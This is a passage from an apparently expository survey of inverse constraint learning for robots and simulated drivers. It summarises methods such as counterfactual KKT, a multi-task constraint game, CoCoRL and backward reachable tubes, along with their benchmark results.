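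For human demonstrations, the researchers relax the conditions and look for the constraint that comes closest to satisfying them. This gives up the guarantee, because nobody knows in general how much a demonstration with a given amount of wasted effort will violate the conditions. They tested this approach on a robot bartender, using five demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. The unknown rules covered the edges of the furniture, the angles at which a drink would spill, and how close the arm could come to a customer without seeming aggressive. The program estimated all 15 unknown numbers in about 17 seconds.

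The method can also handle some uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants. Chou and colleagues tested it on demonstrations that went around a box, using two sets of possible cost functions. The first set had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path as long as possible. That would explain the detours without any obstacle, so the learner could prove nothing. The second set had 20 unknown weights, but every cost function in it penalised longer paths, and the learner recovered the box exactly. Whether a possible motive could explain the detour without a rule therefore matters more than the number of unknown weights.

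Infinitely many constraints often fit the demonstrations, and a robot that avoided everything possibly forbidden might be unable to move. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where no realistic set of demonstrations presses against every obstacle. Its learner keeps every constraint that satisfies the KKT conditions and spreads its prior probability over them. The robot then plans a path with a chosen probability of being safe, and replans as it senses more of its surroundings.

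### Better-paying paths in a learned model

All of these methods need an accurate model of how the robot moves, but Zhang and colleagues learn one from safe demonstrations. Their method, counterfactual KKT, combines a simplified form of the KKT conditions with cheaper paths that it generates with the learned model.

The learner takes a stretch of 24 demonstrated actions, makes 64 randomly altered versions and runs them in the model. It runs the original actions in the model too, so that differences between the model and the real robot don't affect the comparison. Each run's score is its total reward plus an estimate of how much more the robot could earn from where it ends up. Without that estimate, a robot could appear to do better by lunging forward and falling over after the last action. The learner keeps the altered versions that score higher than the original.

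Zhang and colleagues prove that any such version must break a rule if the demonstrator is globally optimal and both the model and the estimate of future reward are exact. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so they checked the invented paths against the true rules. On each of five simulated robots, at least 92% of the paths contained a violation. But the learner trains its constraint network to give the states on a path a high average score, and between 0% and 25% of those states were permitted.

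In the simplest of three sets of experiments, the learner knew the form of the rule and had to find one number from a single demonstration. Its estimate was nearly exact for a simulated quadcopter and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, and was 0.048 instead of 0.04 for a swimming robot. For a four-legged robot called the ant, it estimated −2.05 when the true limit was −3, probably because those demonstrations were further from optimal.

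The second set used four mazes with obstacles of unknown shape. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the learned forbidden area matched the true one by dividing the area they shared by their combined area. The average was 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE, the main earlier method for fixed recordings, and 0.38 for SMODICE, an adapted imitation method. When a planner used the learned maps, the robot spent 4–9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14–21% for ICSDICE. Even with the true map it spent up to 6% there, because it clipped corners.

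In the third set, neither the motion nor the form of the rule was known. The table gives the average number of rule-breaking steps in a trial of 1,000 steps.

| Simulated robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged hopper | Angle of the foot joint | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position on the track | 83.0 | 54.3 |
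| Two-legged walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT learned these constraints from 50,000 steps of safe behaviour, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps that might include violations. But both then used the larger set to train the robot's policy, after removing steps that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can infer the rule without unsafe data, but not that it can train the robot's policy without such data. Staying safe also reduced reward somewhat on three of the five tasks, and SMODICE broke the walker's speed limit less often but earned much less reward.

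Both parts of the method were necessary. With only the KKT conditions, the learned constraint was too permissive on four of the five tasks. With only the invented paths, it rejected every step in the larger set of recordings, because nothing in the training required it to allow the demonstrated behaviour.

The learned model is least reliable away from the demonstrations, which is where the invented paths go. For the version that knows the form of the rule, Zhang and colleagues show that a small error in the model's weights changes the estimated constraint by at most a roughly proportional amount, under certain regularity conditions. This result doesn't cover large errors or the neural-network version, for which the check on the invented paths is the best evidence.

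The method also depends on the accuracy of the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, violations rose on every task, from 15 to 89 steps for the ant with limited joint speeds. Training the approximation to match the slope of the true reward as well as its value reduced this to 67. But that correction uses the true reward, which a learner that needs an approximation wouldn't have.

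### Choosing the next trip

The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration. For each possible version of the constraint, it finds the most uncertain point on the boundary, then places the start and goal so that the shortest permitted path between them should touch the boundary at that point.

The right start and goal depend on the boundary's shape. If the forbidden region bulges outwards, they should lie on either side of the bulge, so that the path bends tightly round it. If the boundary curves inwards, the algorithm places them along a line perpendicular to the boundary. Since the shape isn't known in advance, the algorithm requests both trips.

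In simulations, the researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random, and measured the share of sampled points that each method classified correctly. For a wheeled robot and three different obstacles, the active method scored between 99.6% and 100%, while the random method scored between 94.9% and 99.1%. For a quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the active method scored 99.2% and the random method 94.2%, so the active method made about one-seventh as many errors. The random method's mistakes clustered near the obstacles' edges, where a robot taking the shortest path is most likely to go. The active method also did better with a real robot arm.

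A person might be unable to carry out some of the requests. The algorithm tries to choose permitted starting points, but it has to guess where they are, and in these experiments it accepted some that its model estimated had only a 30% chance of being safe.

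## Ten routes through one maze: rules that forbid too much

An algorithm can get varied evidence by requesting new starts and goals, but everyday life often provides it without any requests, because people do many different jobs in the same place under the same rules. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen, where a helper shouldn't break a plate, whether the job is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A learner that watches only sandwich-making never sees anyone open the dishwasher, and may conclude that opening it is forbidden. Watching someone open it while clearing the table corrects this mistake. Nobody breaks a plate during either job, so the learner can still infer that breaking plates is forbidden.

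This is the same mistake as in the three-route room, where the most likely set of prohibitions covered everything nobody did. Kim and colleagues explain how it arises when a learner trains its own policy to compare with the demonstrator. Such training commonly rewards varied behaviour, so the policy at least occasionally visits every state it can reach. The rule that best separates this policy from the demonstrator then forbids every state the demonstrator didn't visit. A robot that obeyed this rule might have no way to reach a new goal.

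### A game between two players

Kim and colleagues treat the inference as a game between a policy player, which looks for rewarding behaviour, and a constraint player, which proposes rules. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a quantity *f* when an agent follows policy π. The demonstrator's policy is π_E and the known reward is *r*. A candidate rule *c* gives each state and action a cost between −1 and 1. The players compete over

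max over *c* and λ ≥ 0, min over π, of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

This is the demonstrator's total minus the policy's total, after a penalty of λ times the cost. The policy player tries to shrink the difference by earning as much as it can, while the constraint player tries to widen it by putting costs where the policy goes and the demonstrator does not.

The players take turns:

1. The policy player finds the policy that earns the most while incurring no more cost under the current rule than the demonstrator does.
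2. The constraint player compares the demonstrator with all the policies found so far. From a fixed class of candidate rules, it picks the one with the largest gap in cost, subject to a term that keeps its choices stable.
3. After many rounds, the learner keeps the rule that works best on demonstrations it had set aside.

In the first round there is no rule, so the policy takes the shorter of the two bridges. The traveller never does, so the constraint player forbids it, and in the next round the policy takes the longer route, as the traveller did. If there had also been a ford that was quicker than the longer route, the policy would have tried that next, and the constraint player would have forbidden it too. The constraint player would never consider a swamp that only wastes time, unless the policy player tried it for variety.

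Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the rules proposed along the way leads to a policy π with

J(π, c*) − J(π_E, c*) ≤ ε̄T and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r)

Here *c** is the true rule, T is the number of steps in the task, and ε̄ measures how much better the constraint player could have done in hindsight. With a suitable algorithm, ε̄ shrinks towards zero over the rounds. The policy then breaks the true rule no more than the demonstrator does, and earns at least as much.

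The reward result holds because the demonstrator's own behaviour always meets the cost limit in step 1, so the best policy within that limit earns at least as much as the demonstrator. The safety result assumes the true rule is one of the candidates. If the policies kept breaking that rule more than the demonstrator did, the constraint player would have gained by choosing that rule, and a player that learns from its past choices can't miss such a gain for long.

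The theorem does not guarantee that the learner finds the true rule, because two rules that differ only in places the demonstrator never goes may fit the demonstrations equally well. Kim and colleagues think recovering the true rule is the wrong goal for realistic problems, since it takes strong assumptions and a robot can behave well without it. Their theorem also allows the demonstrator to waste effort, whereas the proofs by Chou and colleagues require a demonstrator who is optimal or whose waste has a known limit.

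The policy player learns by trial and error, and Zhang and colleagues point out that methods of this kind may break the real rule repeatedly during training. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they rule out training on a real robot around real plates.

### Why several goals help

The game extends easily to several tasks that share a rule and a physical environment but have different rewards. Each task gets its own policy player and its own λ, and one constraint player proposes a single rule for all of them. The objective is the sum of the differences across tasks, so the constraint player now loses by forbidding a place that any demonstrator visits.

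Suppose the demonstrations of each task visit a random 30% of the permitted cells in a maze. One task leaves 70% of the permitted cells unvisited, three tasks leave 34%, and ten leave 3%. Real routes share corridors, so the unvisited fraction falls more slowly than this, but demonstrations never visit the forbidden cells, however many tasks there are.

New goals also strengthen the evidence that a cell is forbidden when they make that cell worth crossing, as a new starting point would in the three-route room.

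Kim and colleagues work out when the demonstrations would determine the true rule exactly. They describe each demonstrator by a list of how often they take each action in each state. Multiplying each entry by its cost and adding up the results gives the demonstrator's total cost, so a limit on that total is a flat boundary in the space of all such lists. Just as two points fix a line and three fix a plane, fixing this boundary takes as many demonstrators as there are pairs of states and actions. A 9-by-9 grid with eight directions of movement needs 648.

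Every demonstrator must act optimally and reach the limit, meaning that breaking the rule would have earned more. None may behave like a mixture of the others. The condition also requires every demonstrator to take every action at least occasionally. That suits a budget, such as "spend no more time in the left lane than in the right", but read strictly it excludes a plain prohibition, because people who obey one never take the forbidden action.

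According to *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), if the learner considers every possible reward, IRL also does not reliably find one that still works when the transition probabilities change slightly and the constraint limits change arbitrarily. Restricting the possible rewards in a suitable way solves the problem.

Restricting the candidates also helps with rules. Kim and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that doesn't require the learner to identify the true rule. It assumes that the observed tasks are a random sample from some population and that new tasks come from the same population. With enough tasks, the learner can estimate how well every candidate rule would do on average across that population. By the inequality in their proof, estimating this to within ε per step for all *N* candidates, with a probability of failure of at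 most δ, takes about

K = (2 / ε²) × ln(2N / δ)

tasks. For 1,000 candidate rules, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 2,100 tasks. A million candidates would need about 3,500, so a much larger class of rules is affordable, but halving the error would quadruple the number of tasks.

Once the constraint player has played enough rounds, the resulting policies exceed the demonstrators' violations by at most 3ε per step and fall short of their reward by at most 2ε per step. With ε = 0.1, the excess could be as large as 0.3 per step, which is a weak guarantee when costs range from −1 to 1. This is a worst-case bound, and the method may do much better in practice. The bound also applies only to the average over tasks, so a robot could satisfy it while behaving badly on one rare kind of task.

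### A speed limit and a line on the ground

Kim and colleagues first tested the game on single tasks with the ant, a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for progress in the *x* direction. In one version, its speed could not exceed 0.75. In the other, it had to stay on one side of a slanting line, with *y* at least half of *x*, so running straight ahead would eventually take it across. The learner saw 20 trajectories from a robot trained to obey the rule.

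The researchers compared their method with an adaptation of Chou and colleagues' approach, which finds higher-reward behaviour once and fits a rule to it once. The tasks ran for more than 1,000 steps, too long for the original sampling method, so they used reinforcement learning to find the higher-reward behaviour. They also replaced the integer program with a regression. The comparison therefore mostly shows the effect of the repeated rounds. The table gives the error in the learned limit, and the total reward and violation relative to the demonstrator's.

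| Rule and learner | Error in the limit | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line: game, round 1 | 0.052 | 569 less | 270 less |
| Line: game, round 10 | 0.000 | 72 more | 134 less |
| Line: one search, one fit | 0.311 | 385 less | 1,958 more |
| Speed: game, round 1 | 0.249 | 12 less | 244 more |
| Speed: game, round 10 | 0.006 | 47 more | 22 more |
| Speed: one search, one fit | 0.246 | 28 more | 135 more |

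The game recovered both rules almost exactly from one task. It avoided the problem of forbidding everything unseen because the researchers allowed only rules that were linear in the robot's speed or position, and such rules can't exclude every patch of ground the demonstrator missed.

They then added random noise to the demonstrator's actions. The learner no longer recovered the exact limits, but its policy received more reward than the noisy demonstrator and was just as safe. A wasteful demonstrator thus harmed the accuracy of the learned rule more than the behaviour based on it, as the theorem suggests.

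### The maze

For the ten-task experiment, Kim and colleagues put the ant in a maze with walls it could walk through, with a penalty of one unit for every step inside a wall. Each task had a different goal in the rightmost column of cells and two possible starting positions on the left. The demonstrators had access to the wall positions and went round the walls. The learner, which represented the rule with a neural network, had to infer where the walls were from these routes, without interacting with the real maze.

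From demonstrations of a single task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. It approximately recovered the real maze when the demonstrations from all ten tasks were pooled. Within one round of the game, its policies matched the demonstrators in reward and violations on every task.

The researchers also tried training ten separate networks, one for each goal, and combining their answers. Neither averaging the answers nor taking the highest one worked. Both methods would fail if each network treats nearly everything off its own route as wall. For a cell on three of the ten routes, the other seven networks would answer "wall", so the average would be 0.7 and the cell would count as forbidden. Taking the highest answer is even stricter, since one network can forbid a cell that the other nine allow. In pooled training, the three visits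 are direct evidence that the cell is allowed.

The maze experiment is good evidence that pooling removes false prohibitions. It doesn't test the theorem about new tasks, because the learner was judged only on the ten goals it had demonstrations for. Those goals were also all on one side of the maze, so false prohibitions might still block a robot with a goal elsewhere.

### Permitting only mixtures

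Both the game and the earlier methods require knowing what each demonstrator was trying to achieve, but in traffic an observer rarely knows why a driver chose a particular route or speed. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces CoCoRL, a learner that doesn't need this information. CoCoRL assumes that the demonstrations are safe and permits only behaviour that it can show to be safe as well.

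It summarises each demonstration by the expected totals of several features, such as time spent close to other cars. Each unknown rule limits a weighted sum of these totals. Suppose one driver spends 10 seconds per trip close to other cars and never speeds, while another never gets close but speeds for 20 seconds per trip. Someone who drives like the first on half of all trips and like the second on the rest averages 5 seconds close to other cars and 10 seconds speeding, and obeys every limit of this kind that both drivers obey. The learner therefore permits any policy whose totals equal those of some mixture of the demonstrations.

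Lindner and colleagues prove that every such policy is safe, even if the demonstrators were far from optimal. They also prove that the permitted set can't be any larger without further assumptions. For any policy outside it, some combination of goals and rules would make all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. In the example, the set excludes a driver who never speeds and never gets close to other cars. A person can see that this driver is the safest of all, but the learner doesn't know which features are harmful.

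They also explain why a reward learned by IRL is a poor substitute for a limit. Suppose a delivery robot may use a shortcut on at most half of its trips, and does best by using it on exactly half. A reward can make this mixture optimal only if both routes earn the same amount, but then using the shortcut on every trip is also optimal, which breaks the rule.

A single penalty shared by several tasks can also fail. If the shortcut is worth one unit to one robot and five to another, the penalty would have to be exactly one for the first and exactly five for the second. Kim and colleagues reply that their method avoids this problem because each task has its own λ, which scales the shared rule. A hard prohibition doesn't have the problem, since a penalty of ten would keep both robots off the shortcut.

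Lindner and colleagues tested their method on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them. Over 100 random grids, the method consistently returned safe policies, including when they gave the agent new goals or removed the randomness from its movements. None of the three IRL methods learned safe policies, although one of them was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

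Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures only replays what it has seen, so it may do very badly on a new task. The grid results partly support them. One baseline picked whichever demonstrated policy earned the most under the new reward, and it performed exactly as well as CoCoRL as long as the environment stayed the same. This is expected when rewards are linear in the features, because no mixture can then earn more than the best single demonstration.

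The objection is less convincing in the driving experiment. There the learner saw only left and right turns at a four-way junction and then had to drive straight across. It could do this because a policy only has to match the totals of a mixture of demonstrations, so its actions can be ones nobody demonstrated. With about 200 demonstrations, its policies earned high rewards and remained safe. The IRL method usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. With fewer demonstrations, CoCoRL's planner sometimes found no permitted policy, and the car then stopped before the junction, where it was safe but earned no reward.

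How well the method generalises therefore depends on the features. If every cell of a map is a separate feature, a learner that matches the totals can do little except replay the demonstrations. With a few broad features, such as speed and distance, the learner has much more freedom, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the true rules depend on anything else. A car whose features didn't include the colour of traffic lights could match the totals and still drive through a red light.

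Kim and colleagues accept a different risk. Their learner can permit behaviour quite unlike the demonstrations, which is safe only if the rewards are known and its class of rules includes the true one. In the two-bridge example, it would let a new traveller use the shorter bridge if the first traveller had no reason to use it. CoCoRL would not allow this if use of the bridge were among its features, but it would do so without inferring that a prohibition exists.

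### When the learned rule depends on the vehicle

Even with perfect coverage, the pooled rule may not be the one the demonstrators had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) considers a driver crossing a forest with only one rule, not to hit a tree. A careful driver avoids the trees and also every combination of position and speed from which hitting one is inevitable. Control engineers call this larger set of states the backward reachable tube.

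Qadri and colleagues prove that a driver who must avoid only the trees and one who must avoid the whole tube have the same optimal policies, so their demonstrations look identical. If demonstrations cover the rest of the state space, an ideal version of the game marks the whole tube as forbidden. A single demonstrator rarely covers that much of it, but several tasks together come closer.

The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, while one that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25. If neither can swerve, a learner trained on drivers of the first car would forbid being 30 metres from a wall at that speed, although the second car could still stop in time.

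The researchers tested this with a simulated car, a round obstacle and about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the car could change its speed and direction much more sharply than the other. The learned region roughly matched the tube in each case and was larger for the sluggish car, with some errors where there were few demonstrations. A rule learned from the sluggish car would make the agile one too cautious, but a rule learned from a car agile enough to avoid any collision transfers well, because that car's tube is no larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a rule from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the rules forbid.

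For a robot that keeps the same body, the tube is more useful than the obstacle because it shows when the robot has to act. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses a variation of the multi-task method to train a safety filter. The filter leaves the robot's ordinary controller alone until a command would take the robot out of the safe region, then substitutes the nearest safe command. Instead of a reward, the learner uses a controller that heads for the goal without regard to safety, and it infers the rule from where the demonstrator departs from that controller.

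The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a collision or other failure and the percentage that reached the goal. The last two columns show the results for a filter trained with the true safety labels.

| Simulated system | Failures, learned rule | Successes, learned rule | Failures, true labels | Successes, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding a circle | 0.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
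| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.6 | 99.4 |
| Car avoiding a square | 1.8 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1 | 77.2 | 1.5 | 98.0 |

The learned rule worked almost as well as true labels for the pendulum and the car, but clearly worse for the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a shortcut that saved training time. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor crashed in 9.3% of trials and succeeded in 87.6%.

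Only the point robot had demonstrations with different goals, 150 in all. The other systems varied the starting position but kept one goal. Yang and Sibai describe the extension to several controllers but don't test it. Even with the point robot, false prohibitions persisted where coverage was poor. Its demonstrations all passed close to the obstacle, and the learner marked the open space farther away as unsafe.

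### Different people, same rules

In the maze, the learner knew which goal belonged to each demonstration. The algorithm of Shah and colleagues, tested on grass-lovers and rock-lovers, isn't given these labels. On a 5-by-5 grid, its map of forbidden cells had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for that of Anwar and colleagues. If a map marks each cell only as allowed or forbidden, these errors amount to about one, six and nine wrong cells out of 25.

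Telling the groups apart seems to contribute little to the improvement. When Shah and colleagues made the algorithm treat everyone as having the same taste, the average error over 50 sets of demonstrations was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 for two tastes. The algorithm found 93.5% of the forbidden cells with one taste and 95.5% with two, a difference much smaller than the variation between sets. Most of the advantage over the older methods must come from something else, perhaps estimating the rewards instead of taking them as given.

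The test didn't show whether the algorithm can distinguish a forbidden place from one that everybody dislikes, because both kinds of walker disliked water and were also unable to enter it. The algorithm also needs the number of kinds of people as an input, and it can infer only hard prohibitions.

Asking people to compare options gives more direct evidence. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider users who choose between pairs of recorded trajectories. The users have different goals, unknown to the learner, but all object to the same unsafe actions. A rejected trajectory is usually better evidence than an untaken action because the user saw it and turned it down, whereas the traveller at the bridge might never have heard of the shorter route.

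Lin and Brown represent the shared rule as a penalty of K for each unsafe action. Personal rewards range from −1 to 1 per step, so a user's total personal reward can differ by at most 2L between two trajectories of L steps. If K is greater than 2L, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, whatever their goal. A reward model trained on enough of these comparisons will therefore rank safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour.

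But the model also learns the users' goals, especially those of whoever supplies most of the data. When one group preferred a simulated robot to stand still and provided ten times as many comparisons as the others, the learned reward favoured standing still. A robot that adds this reward to a new task takes on that group's goal along with the safety rule.

Lin and Brown therefore use the comparisons to learn a range of skills, each suited to one kind of user, and let the robot pursue a new task only by switching between them. Like CoCoRL, the method enforces safety by restricting the robot to combinations of acceptable behaviour, without having to write down the rule. Across six simulated environments, two versions of the method reduced violations to 2–3% of those by a robot optimising only for the task, and earned 92–93% as much reward as a method that knew the true safety rule. Adding the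 learned reward to the task reward with equal weights gave 5% for violations and 82% for reward.

The users in these experiments were simulated and all agreed about safety. When the researchers flipped some of the answers at random, violations rose but performance on the tasks hardly changed. They also ran a small language-model-style test, in which an agent chose between pairs of candidate responses, some of them harmful. An agent trained only on the task had a safety cost of 0.24 and a reward of 0.95. Restricting it to the learned skills lowered the safety cost to zero and the reward to 0.75.

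## Highway drivers: a prohibition or only a large cost?

A driver stuck behind a slow lorry could often gain time by tailgating it, but most drivers keep their distance. They may be following a rule, or they may find a small gap so unpleasant that the time saved isn't worth it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on an ordinary day, but their predictions may differ when the driver is rushing someone to hospital.

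Scobee and Sastry's algorithm checked squares of floor one at a time, but a learner can't check a road this way because speed and distance vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues' method uses a neural network instead.

### Scoring every step

The network takes a state and an action and returns a score ζ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single forbidden step rules out the whole trajectory. The probability of a trajectory with total reward R is proportional to exp(βR) times the trajectory's score.

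Training repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much of the known reward as possible while staying almost entirely within what the network permits.
2. Collect trajectories from this policy and compare them with the demonstrations.
3. Change the network in the direction (average gradient of log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average gradient of log ζ over the policy's trajectories).

The third step subtracts the policy's average from the demonstrators' average, as in maximum-entropy IRL, but with log ζ in place of the reward. The two averages cancel where the policy behaves like the demonstrators, and the score falls where only the policy goes.

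Suppose tailgating is worth 2 units more than keeping back, β = 1, and keeping back has a score of 1. If tailgating starts with a score of 0.5, the policy tailgates 79% of the time, so the update lowers the score sharply. At a score of 0.1 the policy tailgates 42% of the time, and at 0.01 only 7%, so the updates shrink as the policy's behavior gets closer to the demonstrators'. If tailgating were worth 2 units less than keeping back, the policy would choose it only 6% of the time at a score of 0.5, and the score would fall much more slowly.

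An extra term favours scores close to 1, to keep the network from forbidding more than necessary. Training a new policy is slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse old trajectories for several updates. They weight each step by its new score divided by its old score, and train a new policy once the old policy is too out of date.

### Using the rule on another robot

In one test, an agent earned 3 units each time it drove onto a gold tile on a rectangular track. The demonstrator went round the track, as the designer intended, but an agent given only the reward could earn more by stepping back and forth on one tile. In two other tests, the simulated half-cheetah and ant were not allowed to go further back than *x* = −3, although both move more easily backwards than forwards.

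The method matched the demonstrator in all three tests, as did a variant of imitation learning that adds log ζ to the reward as a penalty. A simpler method, which trained an ordinary classifier to separate the demonstrations from the unconstrained agent's behaviour, did much worse.

Anwar and colleagues then applied the rules learned from the ant to two other robots: an ant with two disabled legs and a point-like robot that earned reward by circling the origin at a distance of 10. For the point-like robot, they retrained the networks on position alone, because it has no legs or joints.

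Only the rule from the main method allowed the new robots to match an expert. Robots given the rules from the other two methods never crossed the boundary, but they earned less reward than robots that ignored the boundary, even though crossing it ended the trial. Those rules evidently forbade too much. The imitation method had performed well on the original ant, so good behaviour on one task did not show that it had learned the right rule.

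### Limits imposed on recorded traffic

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces a driving test built from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German highway traffic. The test divides the recordings into 3,041 scenes. In each trial, the learner controls one car in a randomly chosen scene, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. The learner's car must reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting another vehicle. One version adds a speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and another requires a gap of at least 20 metres between cars.

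The researchers chose these limits themselves. Nobody knows the exact rules that the recorded drivers followed, so a rule learned from them could not be checked against a correct answer. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an artificial driver that knew the limits, discarded the trips in which it broke them, and used the rest as demonstrations. The recorded drivers supply only the surrounding traffic.

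Liu and colleagues chose the speed and gap limits to make the test workable. They tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, which are closer to the legal limits in most countries. But they report that the German highways had no speed limit, and in many scenes the learner's car was already above the limit being tested at the start. They also tried a minimum gap of 60 metres, which matches the recommended two-second gap at the average speed of about 30 metres per second. Even a driver that knew this rule often left the road to keep the gap. The final limit of 20 metres is only two-thirds of a second at the same speed.

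The table shows the percentage of trips that broke the limit and the average reward collected before any violation. VICRL, the researchers' own method, learns a distribution over possible scores for each action instead of a single score.

| Method | Speed: trips with violations | Speed: reward | Distance: trips with violations | Distance: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty added to the reward | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
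| Classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Method of Anwar and colleagues | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

The car using the learned penalty had the fewest violations but went off the road much more often than the others. Cars using the other three methods drove better but still broke the limit on about a quarter to two-fifths of their trips. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later reported fewer violations and higher rewards on both tasks.

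These results don't show how close the learned limits came to 40 metres per second or 20 metres, because the benchmark measures only the resulting driving. Liu and colleagues could inspect the learned rules on a 7-by-7 grid. There, most methods learned a policy that closely matched the demonstrator's, but the set of forbidden cells was usually too large.

The highway benchmark therefore tests whether a learner can recover a known limit in complicated traffic. It provides no evidence that these methods can discover a rule that real drivers follow.

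### Drivers who sometimes break the rule

Real drivers also break rules, but the benchmark's demonstrations include no violations. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of violations in the half-cheetah task, with demonstration sets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories crossed the boundary. The learners' violations rose with the share of bad demonstrations. The method of Anwar and colleagues was the most robust, but it also did much worse at 80%.

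*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) allows for violations by learning a soft constraint, which is a limit on the average. Suppose a learner sees 100 car trips, and the driver tailgates for 5 seconds on each of two trips and never on the other 98. A learner that accepts only prohibitions with no exceptions has to conclude that tailgating is allowed. A learner of soft constraints can infer a limit of 0.1 seconds of tailgating per trip, on average.

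The method of Gaurav and colleagues alternates between two steps. First, it finds the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its average cost within a fixed limit. Then it changes the cost function to raise the cost of the policies found so far, while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the limit. Fixing the limit doesn't restrict which rules the method can learn, because doubling both the costs and the limit leaves the rule unchanged.

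Gaurav and colleagues prove that this process ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the demonstrator's if the best policy is unique. The version they ran simplifies the second step and loses this guarantee, although it still converged in their experiments. They also demonstrated it on real highway driving, but nobody knows the exact rules drivers follow, so the learned rule can't be compared with a true limit.

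A soft constraint can also permit long violations if they are rare. In the tailgating example, a driver who tailgates for 10 seconds on one trip in 100 satisfies the same limit. And the learner cannot tell whether the original driver was allowed to tailgate a little or was forbidden to and slipped twice.

### Where a prohibition and a cost differ

All of these methods assume the reward is known, but a learner can still explain the absence of tailgating with either a prohibition or a penalty subtracted from the reward.

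Suppose again that β = 1 and that tailgating gains the driver 2 units on an ordinary trip. One possible driver assigns tailgating a cost of 10, and another treats it as forbidden. The table shows how often each would tailgate as the gain rises.

| Gain from tailgating | Driver with a cost of 10 | Driver with a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 98% | 0% |

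The driver with the cost tailgates on about one in 3,000 ordinary trips, so 9,000 ordinary trips without tailgating would favour the prohibition by only about 20 to 1. A single trip on which the driver could gain 14 units by tailgating but didn't would favour it by 56 to 1.

That trip would not rule out a larger cost, since a driver who assigns tailgating a cost of 30 would almost certainly keep back too. If drivers keep back even when they have more to gain from tailgating, the smallest cost that could plausibly explain their behavior rises, but no finite number of observations rules out every cost. In practice, the learner's penalty only needs to be large enough for the situations in which the learner will be used.

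### The case for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the learner doesn't need a separate constraint during training. In Kim and colleagues' multi-task game, the learner chooses a cost function, a multiplier λ that scales it, and a policy. The multiplier is redundant if the learner can choose a cost function of any size, because a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 6 has the same effect as a cost of 6 with a multiplier of 1.

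Hugessen and colleagues prove this for any class of cost functions in which every non-negative multiple of a member is also a member. The remaining problem is ordinary IRL, except that the learner starts from the known task reward and infers only what to subtract from it. For a single task, this leaves two nested optimisation problems instead of three.

They tested the simpler method on the benchmark's five simulated robots, each with a limit on its position. By most measures, even the basic version broke the limits less often than the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' method. It also tended to earn more reward before any violation, though the difference was not always statistically significant. A version with three practical changes to the training earned significantly more on all four summary measures. The most useful change replaced a fixed cap on the learned cost with a term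 that keeps the cost low on demonstrated behaviour.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the multiplier, because the two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues tried the older method with their own algorithm, it performed poorly. Results varied considerably between runs. The researchers conclude that IRL can compete with the more complicated methods, but not that it is always better.

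Hugessen and colleagues also apply their argument to transfer between tasks. A learner can infer a penalty with IRL, then use the same function as a constraint in the next task, with a new multiplier to suit the new reward. They say that nothing is lost by doing this. Something may be lost, though, if the learner keeps the penalty at its original size.

### When the penalty is too small

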